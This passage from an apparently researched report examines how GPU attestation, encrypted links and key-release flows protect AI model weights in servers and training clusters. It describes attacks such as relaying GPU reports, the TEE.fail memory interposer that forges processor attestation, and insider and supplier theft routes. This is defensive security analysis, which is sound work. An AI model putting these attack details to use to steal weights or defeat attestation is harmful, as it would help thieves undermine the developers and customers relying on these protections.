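| Measurements against reference values | All twelve match |
| Number of devices, without duplicates | Eight GPUs and four switches, as expected |
| Identities against a list made at installation | Fails, because B3 is not on server A's list |
| Signed lists of connected devices | Fails, because B3 connects to server B's switches |

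The first three checks apply to one device at a time. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists results of such checks, including whether a GPU's nonce and measurements matched.

The last check requires each device's signed report to list the devices at the other end of that device's links. Each of the eight GPUs on an HGX H100 board connects to all four switches, which makes 32 GPU-switch pairs. In an honest set, each pair appears in both the GPU's report and the switch's. Here, only the 28 pairs that involve A1 to A7 appear in both. B3's report lists four switches that sent no reports, and the reports from server A's switches all list A8, which sent no report. The verifier can reject the set without any earlier record of the machine. The same comparison would expose an extra GPU that has working links to the switches but sends no report.

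Checking that the reports agree would not help if the operator forwarded all twelve requests to server B. The reports would agree even though the developer's software ran on server A. To catch this, the verifier needs evidence that connects the GPUs to the processor running that software.

Normally the NVIDIA driver in the developer's confidential VM makes the connection by agreeing on encryption keys with the GPU. If the VM and driver are genuine, and the GPU that holds the keys also signed the report, the operator gains little by forwarding a report. The verifier uses the CPU's own report to check that the VM is genuine. *C8s* (2026), a design for running containers on confidential machines, therefore treats the CPU as the trust anchor for GPU attestation.

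### NVIDIA's modes for one to eight GPUs

NVIDIA's confidential modes for Hopper and Blackwell differ in what they cover, but all of them need a CPU that supports confidential VMs, through either Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP.

| Mode | Encrypted links | Devices that report | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU, Hopper or Blackwell | Processor to GPU | Processor and GPU | No direct traffic between GPUs |
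| Protected PCIe, Hopper | Processor to GPU | Processor, eight GPUs and four NVSwitches | NVLink traffic is readable |
| Multi-GPU, Blackwell | Processor to GPU, and NVLink | Processor and GPUs | Tenant cannot verify the software that configures the switches |

#### One GPU

A GPU in this mode cannot exchange data directly with other GPUs, and a network card cannot read its memory without going through the processor. The mode therefore suits models that fit on one GPU. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports a speed of about 10 megabytes per second between GPUs when NVLink was disabled and the software fell back to ordinary network messages.

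Sources disagree about how the GPU's own memory is protected. *C8s* describes it as encrypted, but Gu and colleagues attribute its protection to access controls. NVIDIA (2025) mentions encrypted video memory only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips sit outside the GPU package, so access controls are the more likely explanation for the H100 and B200.

Encryption also slows some work enough to tempt operators to leave it off. On a B300, Yin and Wang found almost no change in the GPU's calculation speed, but transfers from the processor fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Throughput when serving a language model fell by between 1% and 28%, depending on the workload. Loading a 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds, but a purpose-built loader cut this to about 8. These are single measurements from employees of Phala, a confidential-computing company.

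#### Protected PCIe on Hopper

Protected PCIe assigns all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches of a Hopper baseboard to one VM. It works only on air-cooled HGX systems. The GPUs encrypt their traffic to the processor, but NVIDIA left the NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted for performance.

A reply in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that someone with physical access could therefore compromise data on NVLink. It adds that NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to find equipment that decodes it. This gives some protection against a technician acting alone, but much less against a state with its own engineers. An attacker could also do without such equipment by running altered firmware on an NVSwitch, which already handles the traffic. The switch reports therefore matter more in this mode than they would if the GPUs encrypted NVLink.

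NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a complete check, with these main steps:

1. The tool counts the devices and finds eight GPUs and four NVSwitches.
2. It checks that each device is in the right mode.
3. It creates one nonce for the eight GPUs, collects their reports and verifies them.
4. It creates a second nonce and does the same for the four switches.
5. It checks that the devices are connected as expected.
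6. It sets the GPUs to "ready".

The shared nonce in step 3 does not show that the eight reports came from one server. Only step 5 addresses the connections, and its value depends on where the tool gets the list of connections, since an operator could edit a list that came from the host.

The tool runs on the machine it checks, so its "success" message means little to an outsider who hasn't also verified the VM. Customers also cannot change its built-in acceptance rules, so a developer who wants to reject a firmware version that NVIDIA still accepts has to add a separate check.

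Long jobs are also a problem because, according to NVIDIA, this mode cannot replace encryption keys while a VM is running. Each transfer between the processor and a GPU uses one counter value, and transfers fail when the counter runs out. To get new keys, the operator has to shut down the VM and start a new one. Until then, an eavesdropper can record more and more traffic encrypted under the same key.

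#### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Multi-GPU support came later than the hardware. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode with up to eight GPUs and encrypted NVLink, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month listed B200 support only with one GPU per VM. A user in the forum thread later reported eight-GPU B200 systems working with driver 590. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container design now list multi-GPU B200 support if one VM receives all the GPUs.

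The B300 can be more flexible. Yin and Wang divided one eight-GPU server into partitions of one, two, four or eight GPUs, each for a separate customer. Two GPUs inside one confidential VM exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second. Two customers could each use two GPUs at the same time, and each saw only its own GPUs. Four-GPU VMs started with healthy links, but a bug in the host's software prevented a full test with eight GPUs.

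The partitions depend on Fabric Manager, an NVIDIA program on the host that configures the NVSwitches. A customer can verify the VM, the GPUs and their confidential mode, and can see whether the links appear healthy, but cannot verify which version of Fabric Manager is running, how the operator configured it, or the NVLink routing tables.

A malicious operator might therefore send one customer's traffic to another customer's GPU. Encryption should make the data unreadable there, as long as each GPU shares keys only with the right partners. Yin and Wang tested whether honest partitions worked, so their results don't show how well the system resists a hostile host.

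Hopper and Blackwell have nearly opposite weaknesses. For Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, NVIDIA requires customers to install Fabric Manager, so it presumably runs inside the customer's VM, where the processor's report can cover it. The customer would then control the switches, but the data passing through them is unencrypted. On a partitioned Blackwell B300, the data is encrypted but the operator controls the switches.

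*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes model weights as protected whenever they are on the processor, the GPUs or the links. This is a fair summary of the design, but in practice the protection also depends on the operator's switch configuration and on the processor's report being genuine.

### Vera Rubin: launch claims and technical evidence

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors in one rack, so a verifier would have to account for 108 chips as well as the switches. At the January 2026 launch, NVIDIA presented the whole rack as one confidential machine. Later documents support parts of this claim.

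| Subject | What NVIDIA claims | Technical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Every bus, across processors, GPUs and NVLink | Launch coverage without details of keys or protocols |
| Attestation | Hardware-level attestation for the rack | Measurement list for the NVLink 6 switch chip and certificates for the switch tray |
| One trusted unit | First trusted execution environment at rack scale | Abstract of a June 2026 talk that mentions a multi-node solution |
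| Customer support | In production, with named cloud providers | Container release notes as of May 2026 list Hopper and Blackwell systems, but not Rubin |

The encryption claim comes from launch reports by VentureBeat and StorageReview. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* traces the rack-scale claim to an NVIDIA briefing. These reports are good evidence of what NVIDIA intended to sell, but they do not explain how a customer would check these claims.

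The talk abstract is more informative because it names unsolved problems. Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of NVIDIA, describe attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a challenge. They also list the difficulty of binding separate components to prevent relay and substitution, the attacks in the example of servers A and B. NVIDIA may have solved this for Vera Rubin, but the abstract gives no method.

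Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA Confidential Computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. NVIDIA also uses that name for its Hopper and Blackwell modes, so none of the eleven necessarily offers a confidential Vera Rubin rack. Rubin is missing from one set of release notes, but other NVIDIA products may have supported it by late 2026. A buyer should ask for sample reports from a whole rack, with the reference values and the rule for deciding that all the devices belong together.

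### TEE.fail: a stolen processor key and a borrowed GPU report

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik showed how an attacker could forge the processor's report. They named the attack TEE.fail after trusted execution environments, the general term for this kind of hardware isolation. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results.

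The team built an interposer that records the traffic between a processor and its memory. The traffic is encrypted, but the encryption on these servers is deterministic, so identical data can produce identical encrypted values. The team used these repetitions to work out secret keys. The equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of a comparable set-up at about $170,000.

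| Target | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|
| Intel TDX and SGX | A key for certifying attestation reports, from a machine with Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status |
| AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 processors | Signing keys from software inside a confidential VM |
| NVIDIA confidential computing | Acceptance of a GPU report from a different computer |

The Intel result did the most damage to attestation. With the key, the team could sign a report for a confidential VM that did not exist, on any processor. The AMD result shows that secrets inside a VM can leak, but the researchers do not report stealing AMD's attestation key.

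The attack paired the forged processor report with a genuine report from a GPU in another computer, without breaking the GPU or extracting its key. Two applications, one for hosting notebooks and the other a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without hardware protection. Both used dstack, a toolkit from Phala.

A thief could use the forged set to obtain model weights that a developer stores encrypted. If the service that releases the decryption key accepted the set, it would send the key to an unprotected machine, whose operator could then copy the weights.

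### Physical attacks and data-centre insiders

AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks such as this one are outside the scope of SEV-SNP and that it plans no fix. Intel (2025) also kept its position that such attacks are out of scope, and it lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 among the platforms concerned. The B300 server that Yin and Wang tested had Xeon 6 processors.

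NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, but its position is harder to reconcile with the result. Two months before the disclosure, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed a goal of preventing interposers on PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data or code. NVIDIA's encryption can protect the PCIe link, but its goal for DDR memory depends on processor makers, which control that memory's encryption and exclude the attack.

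The exclusion has a reasonable engineering justification. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided deterministic encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Its server design uses weaker encryption to cover up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption engine with a software update, so existing processors will stay vulnerable. A data centre can also make the attack difficult by controlling who opens a server, recording repairs and investigating machines that go offline unexpectedly.

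The case is weaker when the attacker works there. Repair staff routinely open servers and replace memory, so an added device may attract little notice. An administrator could then use the stolen key to misdirect a customer's work, but the two would need to cooperate, or one person would need both kinds of access.

If a verifier accepts any Intel processor in good standing, a thief can also attack a server bought elsewhere, rather than one in the data centre that holds the weights, and use its key to forge reports. Guards at the developer's site wouldn't prevent this. Intel could revoke a key it knew had leaked, but a careful thief would try to keep the theft secret.

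The exclusion is therefore defensible as a limit on what the processor alone can do, but it does not justify ignoring the attack when model weights are at stake. Confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the machine's operator, and in this case they still depend on the operator's physical security. The state attackers considered in the draft SL5 standard can easily afford $1,000 of equipment.

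#### Proving where a processor is

Chuang and colleagues report that several of the affected projects began verifying the location of their processors after the disclosure. A stricter option is to accept only particular processors that the verifier knows are in secure buildings. Either method would stop a thief from using a key taken from a server at home.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that physical custody needs a signed statement separate from the report on the software. Cloud companies can provide some of this evidence. Rezabek et al. (2026) note that Microsoft's Azure service issues tokens after checking a confidential machine's report, and that Google signs certificates for the virtual TPMs on its cloud.

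In the paper's own design, the cloud provider vouches for the machine's physical integrity, but customers do not have to trust the provider to keep their data confidential. This helps a developer who trusts the provider's physical security more than its ordinary administrators. It does little to protect against the provider's repair staff, because a correct certificate would show only that the server is in the building where they work.

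### Binding the processor, GPUs and switches

Several products now check different devices in one procedure. Intel (2026) can attest a confidential VM and NVIDIA GPUs together, including multi-GPU H100 and B200 systems, but relies on NVIDIA's service for the GPUs. Google Cloud's API includes a standard format for evidence from eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitches. Confident Security's free library, announced in Sam's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing*, collects reports from GPUs and Hopper-generation switches, which NVIDIA's service also verifies.

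Checking reports together is convenient, but it does not by itself prove that the devices share a machine. One way to strengthen the connection is to put the GPU's report inside the processor's. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that does this:

1. The VM obtains a signed NVIDIA report on its GPUs.
2. It adds details about the machine and places everything in the user-data field of Intel's report.
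3. The processor signs the combined report.

Swapping in a different GPU report would then invalidate the processor's signature. But the processor signs whatever data the VM supplies, so the verifier still relies on the VM's software to collect reports from the VM's own GPUs. Someone with a stolen Intel key could also sign a false combination. The system requires later requests to come from the same network address. This makes a VM harder to move but is weak evidence about the hardware.

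*PRA-TLS* (2026) uses a key that only one physical machine can derive. One protected program encrypts the verifier's nonce with this key, and another must decrypt it. If an attacker forwards the request to a different machine, the second program derives a different key and the decryption fails. The method covers programs on a processor, and a GPU would need its own way to take part.

Two PCIe standards provide the most direct hardware connection between a processor and a GPU. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a confidential VM accept a specific device into its protected area. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the link, so the processor and GPU no longer need staging buffers in ordinary memory. Both must support the two standards, and any PCIe switch between them must let the encrypted traffic through. Nertney and Mandakolathur list Blackwell as capable of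 this with compatible processors and software. In May 2026, Yin and Wang still described it as yet to reach mainstream software.

TDISP would make it much harder to substitute a device beneath a genuine VM. It would not stop TEE.fail's forgery, because that attack does not need a genuine VM. TDISP also does not cover the NVSwitches. A verifier could use signed lists of connected devices for the switches, and on partitioned Blackwell systems it would also need a report on Fabric Manager. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in its own attested VM and signing the routing tables.

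A developer with enough influence over the data centre can add a simpler measure. Trusted staff can record the identities of each server's processors, GPUs and switches at installation, and the verifier can accept only that exact set. The verifier would then reject B3 in the example and any forged report based on an unknown processor. A key stolen from a listed processor could still be used to forge a report, so the developer has to guard those servers throughout their lives. Every replacement part also requires a change to the list, and whoever approves that change can admit a bad device.

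## What these roots of trust protect when weights are in a training cluster

A training run can spread one model across thousands of GPUs for weeks. The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights and the optimizer state (the running values that the training method uses to adjust the weights). A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has 2 terabytes of weights, which a thief could carry on one solid-state drive.

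Some copies of the weights may be outside the cluster, where roots of trust in a GPU server do not protect them. The lead of the SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft SL5 standard, said in *Security*, a talk from May 2025, that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines and laptops.

### The path of a checkpoint

When a run resumes after a fault, each server loads its part of the last checkpoint. The table shows the path the weights take through a cluster of eight-GPU NVIDIA servers. Saving a new checkpoint moves them through the first four steps in reverse.

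| Step | Firmware that could read the weights | Root of trust for that firmware | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Drives and the storage server's host firmware | Depends on the server maker | Effective if the training server encrypts checkpoints before saving them |
| Network to the training server | Network cards and switches | Some NVIDIA cards sign their own measurements | The same encryption covers this step |
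| Host memory | Host firmware, and the BMC indirectly | ERoTs on a DGX H100, varies elsewhere | Only in a confidential VM |
| PCIe links to the GPUs | PCIe switches and retimers | ERoT for the H100 baseboard's switch, none listed for retimers | Only in confidential mode |
| GPU memory | GPU firmware | On-die FSP, plus an ERoT on the HGX H100 | None while the GPU computes |
| NVLink | NVSwitch firmware | ERoT | Blackwell's multi-GPU confidential mode, but not Hopper's |
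| Network between servers | Network cards and switches | Some NVIDIA cards sign their own measurements | The developer has to add it |

The security of a stored checkpoint depends on which machine encrypts it. If the training server does, a compromised drive could damage the file but not read it. If the storage server does, that server's firmware and operating system can access the unencrypted weights.

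The BMC controls a server on this path, though it is not on the path itself. An intruder could use the BMC's remote storage feature to attach a drive and restart the server from it. The intruder's own operating system could then open any checkpoint the server has a key for.

The network between servers is easy to overlook because the GPU's attestation does not cover it. In ordinary training, network cards read GPU memory directly, so a card's firmware handles whatever the GPUs exchange. Often that is gradients, the corrections that each group of GPUs calculates from its share of the data. The simplest training rule is:

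new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Each training step uses the combined gradients to update the weights, so someone with an early checkpoint and a recording of every combined gradient could calculate the later weights. Practical update rules are more elaborate than simple gradient descent but use the same gradients. In fully sharded training, the weights themselves cross the network. Each of 1,000 GPUs might store only 2 gigabytes of a trillion-parameter model, but it temporarily receives the other layers as it needs them, so an intruder on one server could eventually collect the whole model.

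The B300's ConnectX-8 chips have no ERoT entry, but a verifier can request signed measurements from them. NVIDIA added the ConnectX-8 to its attestation guide in March 2025, two months after BlueField-3. Lambda, a GPU cloud company, runs its BlueField cards in a mode that the server's operating system can't access. This keeps an intruder on the host away from the cards' firmware, but the customer then depends on Lambda to manage that firmware.

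### Releasing a key only after a good report

Attestation protects weights only if a machine must pass it to get something it needs. In Google's data centres, that is a network credential. In NVIDIA's reference architecture for proprietary models, it is the key that decrypts the weights.

NVIDIA designed the architecture for serving models, not training them. A model owner can install its model in a customer's data centre without letting the customer copy it, and the customer can use it without showing its data to the owner. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the version for virtual machines:

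1. The model owner builds and signs the VM image, encrypts the weights, and places the key and a release policy in a key management system at the customer's site.
2. The customer's operator configures the firmware, turns on the GPU's confidential mode and starts the VM.
3. A verifier sends a fresh nonce. The VM returns evidence about the processor, the GPU and its own software, all tied to that nonce.
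4. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values and the owner's policy. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware, disabled security features and revoked certificates.
5. A key broker confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result, then sends the key to the VM over a secure channel.
6. The VM decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to answer requests.

If the operator adds a program to the VM that copies the weights elsewhere, the VM's measurement changes and the VM does not receive the key. The operator still has the encrypted file but cannot use it. In its account of the container version, NVIDIA calls theft of weights by the infrastructure's owner the biggest risk for model providers.

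The protection depends on who supplies the reference values. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for Kubernetes, a system that schedules software across many servers, the platform operator helps register these values. The model owner is trying to guard against this same operator. Unless the owner reviews each value, a dishonest operator could register the hash of an altered VM as good.

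Release of the key may also depend on fewer components than a buyer would expect. For the Kubernetes design, NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a release policy that covers the processor's trusted firmware and the GPU's reference manifest. The appendix mentions no measurements from ERoTs, BMCs or network cards. Under that policy, altered BMC firmware would not delay the key's release, even if the BMC's ERoT had signed a report showing the change.

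NVIDIA's template for the VM design describes a Dell server with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards and one GPU per VM. The test results it lists are that the VM starts, attestation succeeds, the broker releases a test key and the model answers requests. These results show only that the design works on a machine that should pass attestation. A model owner also needs to try an altered image and an outdated firmware release, and confirm that the broker refuses to release the key in both cases.

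### From one server to thousands of GPUs

In training, as in inference, checkpoints should stay encrypted, and the key should be released only to machines with good attestation reports. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference distinguishes the model owner, the data owner and the service provider. Training is simpler in one respect, because an AI developer training its own model usually owns both the model and the data and can write the key release policy alone.

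A training cluster keeps producing new weights, while a serving machine only reads them. Each server in the cluster has to encrypt its part of a new checkpoint before that part leaves protected memory. The developer then has to decide which other machines, such as those that test the model, may decrypt the checkpoint. If one of those machines had weaker rules, a thief could steal the same weights from it more easily.

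False alarms are a serious problem in large clusters. A cluster of 16,000 GPUs has 2,000 eight-GPU servers. If one server check in 1,000 fails for a harmless reason, such as an unfinished firmware update, an average of two servers will fail each time the run starts, and all 2,000 will pass only about 14% of the time. The developer therefore needs spare servers that have already passed.

Training software also changes more often than serving software, and someone must approve a new measurement for every revision. NVIDIA's validated VM has no remote login or administrator shell, which suits a finished product better than code that researchers are still revising. According to NVIDIA, confidential mode also blocks Nsight Systems, a program engineers use to find out why a job is slow.

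NVIDIA's flow also doesn't cover traffic between servers. A developer could extend it by releasing a shared network key on the same conditions as the checkpoint key, so a server that failed its check couldn't decrypt traffic between the others. The developer can't take back either key once a server has it in memory. If someone discovers a firmware flaw halfway through a run, the developer can encrypt later checkpoints with a new key and withhold it from unrepaired servers, but those servers can still decrypt earlier checkpoints with the old key.

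In October 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, an option that fits training better. According to Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), it is for developers of frontier models who rent whole servers and want to manage all the software on them. NVIDIA places the server's owner outside the trusted boundary but still trusts the tenant's host software and administrators. The option should therefore help against a dishonest cloud company, but it offers little protection against the developer's own administrators or an intruder who has stolen one of their accounts.

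### Four thieves

Each of the four thieves below wants a usable copy of the weights. The table assumes that the developer encrypts its checkpoints, releases the key only after successful attestation, and uses confidential VMs.

| Thief | Signature checks on firmware | Key release after attestation | Encryption in use | Best remaining route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder with BMC access | Stop altered firmware, unless the check is faulty | Stops a changed machine from getting the key | Hides weights from the host's software | A bug in approved software, after the key arrives |
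| Technician at the rack | Miss taps on cables and memory | Misses most taps, and a stolen processor key defeats it | Stops taps on the links it covers | Processor memory, or an unencrypted link |
| Supplier who alters boards | Stop altered firmware where a genuine root of trust checks it | Detects a fake chip that lacks a certified identity | Makes a tap on an encrypted link useless | Added hardware that no report covers |
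| Person misusing a vendor's signing key | Accept the malicious firmware | Stops firmware whose hash the developer has not approved | Doesn't help if the firmware runs on the GPU | Firmware with matching reference values |

#### The remote intruder

Key release makes the most difference against an intruder who starts the server from an attached drive. This intruder doesn't have to alter any firmware, so every firmware signature check passes. If the checkpoint key sits in a file that the server can read, the intruder gets the weights. If the key broker requires a report first, the intruder's operating system has the wrong measurement and the broker withholds the key. The broker also withholds it if the intruder blocks the report, though the intruder can still stop the run.

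The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", the class that needs the strongest protection, and checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system. Many developers depend on a cloud company to do this. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a security and performance review of GPU clouds, quotes the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's warning that newer GPU cloud companies have "limited cybersecurity".

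The same access could also let an intruder tamper with a model. In *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, Garland (2026) reports that NVIDIA and the firmware security company Eclypsium demonstrated how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. Eclypsium sells products that address this problem.

#### The technician

A technician who removes a drive gets only an encrypted checkpoint. Tapping a cable between two servers is more likely to work, because all the firmware is still genuine and every attestation report still passes. Only encrypting that traffic would stop the theft. The technician could also try to get the checkpoint key with a TEE.fail attack on the processor's memory.

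The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues relies partly on people to prevent this. It requires the highest of five staff vetting levels for anyone who enters the protected area unescorted, and people there must work in pairs. It also calls for tamper protection around the accelerator's cores and memory.

#### The supplier

A supplier who only rewrites a flash chip before delivery is in much the same position as the remote intruder. Added hardware is harder to detect. A small tap beside a PCIe retimer may have no firmware or identity, so it wouldn't appear in an inventory or sign a report. Listing the devices at installation doesn't help, because the developer would record the altered board as the correct one. Encrypting the PCIe link would make the tap useless, and physical inspection might find it. The SL5 draft calls for inspection, counterfeit detection and tests for tampering.

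#### The person with a signing key

This thief still needs a way to deliver the malicious firmware, such as BMC access or a place in the supply chain. Once the firmware arrives, the root of trust accepts it. Malicious GPU firmware is the worst case because the GPU decrypts the weights before using them.

Attestation can still catch the firmware because its hash is new. A developer who accepts only hashes from releases it has reviewed would refuse to send the key. A developer who accepts anything in NVIDIA's current manifests loses this protection if the thief can also publish a false manifest, and would then have to rely on independent audits. Under the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme, which began in 2023, approved outside reviewers audit firmware and publish reports. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, the project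 added security requirements for specific device types in January 2026.

#### Limiting how fast data can leave

The SL5 draft puts a physical limit on bandwidth out of a "weight enclave", the isolated group of machines that may handle the most sensitive weights. This limit slows any theft over the network, whatever the firmware does, but it doesn't stop a technician from leaving with a drive. The draft's introduction gives no figure for the limit. Sending out 2 terabytes would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second and six months at one megabit per second.

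### Requirements for protecting weights

The term "SL5" comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's company, the report identifies 38 distinct attack methods and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. The report defines five security levels. A system at level 1 can withstand amateurs, one at level 3 can withstand criminal groups or insiders, and one at level 5 can withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

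The 2026 SL5 draft turns the highest level into hardware requirements. Its main requirement for accelerators is that weights arrive encrypted, that only the accelerator decrypts them, and that it encrypts them again before the host can reach them. NVIDIA's key-release design does not meet this requirement because the key goes to a VM on the processor, which decrypts the weights and then sends them to the GPU. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on the processor's protection. The processor can therefore expose the weights even if a developer meets every NVIDIA requirement.

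Roots of trust also cannot stop what the draft calls a "composition attack", because all the code involved has valid signatures. The intruder combines permitted operations, such as copying weights into a buffer and sending the buffer elsewhere. The draft suggests allowing only larger GPU programs that reviewers have checked for leaks, both alone and in combination. It also points to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the processor from the trusted boundary. Commercial versions may be slow to arrive because hardware security features take years to develop, and the task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

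Some of the requirements would change how developers train. Each weight enclave must be in a single building, and any transfer above the bandwidth limit must use encrypted physical media. According to the draft itself, this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but, according to its acknowledgments, do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft is not a government rule. For a July 2026 workshop, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on SL5, on a RAND standard for SL3, and on a data-centre security framework from CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre. SL3 may be the more practical target for most developers today.

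Training clusters also hold more than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to training methods and lists 44 ways to steal them. Some training methods can be explained in a short conversation, so attested firmware does little to protect them.

### Performance cost and use in training

The best public measurements of training in confidential mode come from Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* They fine-tuned two open models on single eight-GPU servers, with confidential mode on and then off. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and updates only a small set of added weights. The last column converts their results into the extra GPU time needed for the same work.

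| Model and GPUs | Method | Throughput lost | Extra GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, H200 (Hopper) | LoRA | 32.3% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 31B, H200 (Hopper) | Full fine-tuning | 18.0% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, B300 (Blackwell) | LoRA | 29.7% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, B300 (Blackwell) | Full fine-tuning | 21.0% | 27% |

At the last rate, a 30-day run would take 38 days. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference, so they have little reason to exaggerate the slowdown. But they tested each mode only once, and none of the tests involved a network between servers.

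Most of the slowdown comes from communication rather than calculation, as in Yin and Wang's tests. On a B300, the time the processor took to issue one command rose from 7.4 to 26 microseconds, and each exchange between GPUs took an extra 10 to 15 microseconds. Full fine-tuning slows down less than LoRA because each step contains more calculation relative to these delays.

NVSwitches can normally add up results from several GPUs as the data passes through, but they need to read the data to do this. Blackwell's confidential mode treats the switches and their firmware as untrusted, so the GPUs have to do the additions themselves. The switches can still do them in Hopper's confidential mode, which treats them as trusted.

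These losses are much larger than NVIDIA's advertising suggests. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises up to 98% of unprotected performance, but that figure comes from inference benchmarks. Chugh, in *GPU Confidential Computing*, reports a much worse figure for training, a 41-fold slowdown, compared with an overhead below 7% for inference. The training figure apparently comes from a 2025 study of distributed training, probably the multi-GPU Hopper study that Verma and Drean say used emulated drivers. Verma and Drean's measurements on real servers are therefore a better guide.

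There is little public evidence of confidential training. NVIDIA lists training as a use for GPU attestation, and Tinfoil, working with Workshop Labs, has measured the overhead of further training for Kimi K2-Thinking, a large open model. Most named uses are for serving models. Cohere's *Supported Models* describes inference on confidential GPUs, and Cohere plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to the same service. In an account of its work with Google Cloud, NVIDIA mentions confidential computing for Gemini models but not for Thinking Machines Lab's training on GB300 racks. None of these companies describes training a frontier model from scratch in confidential mode.
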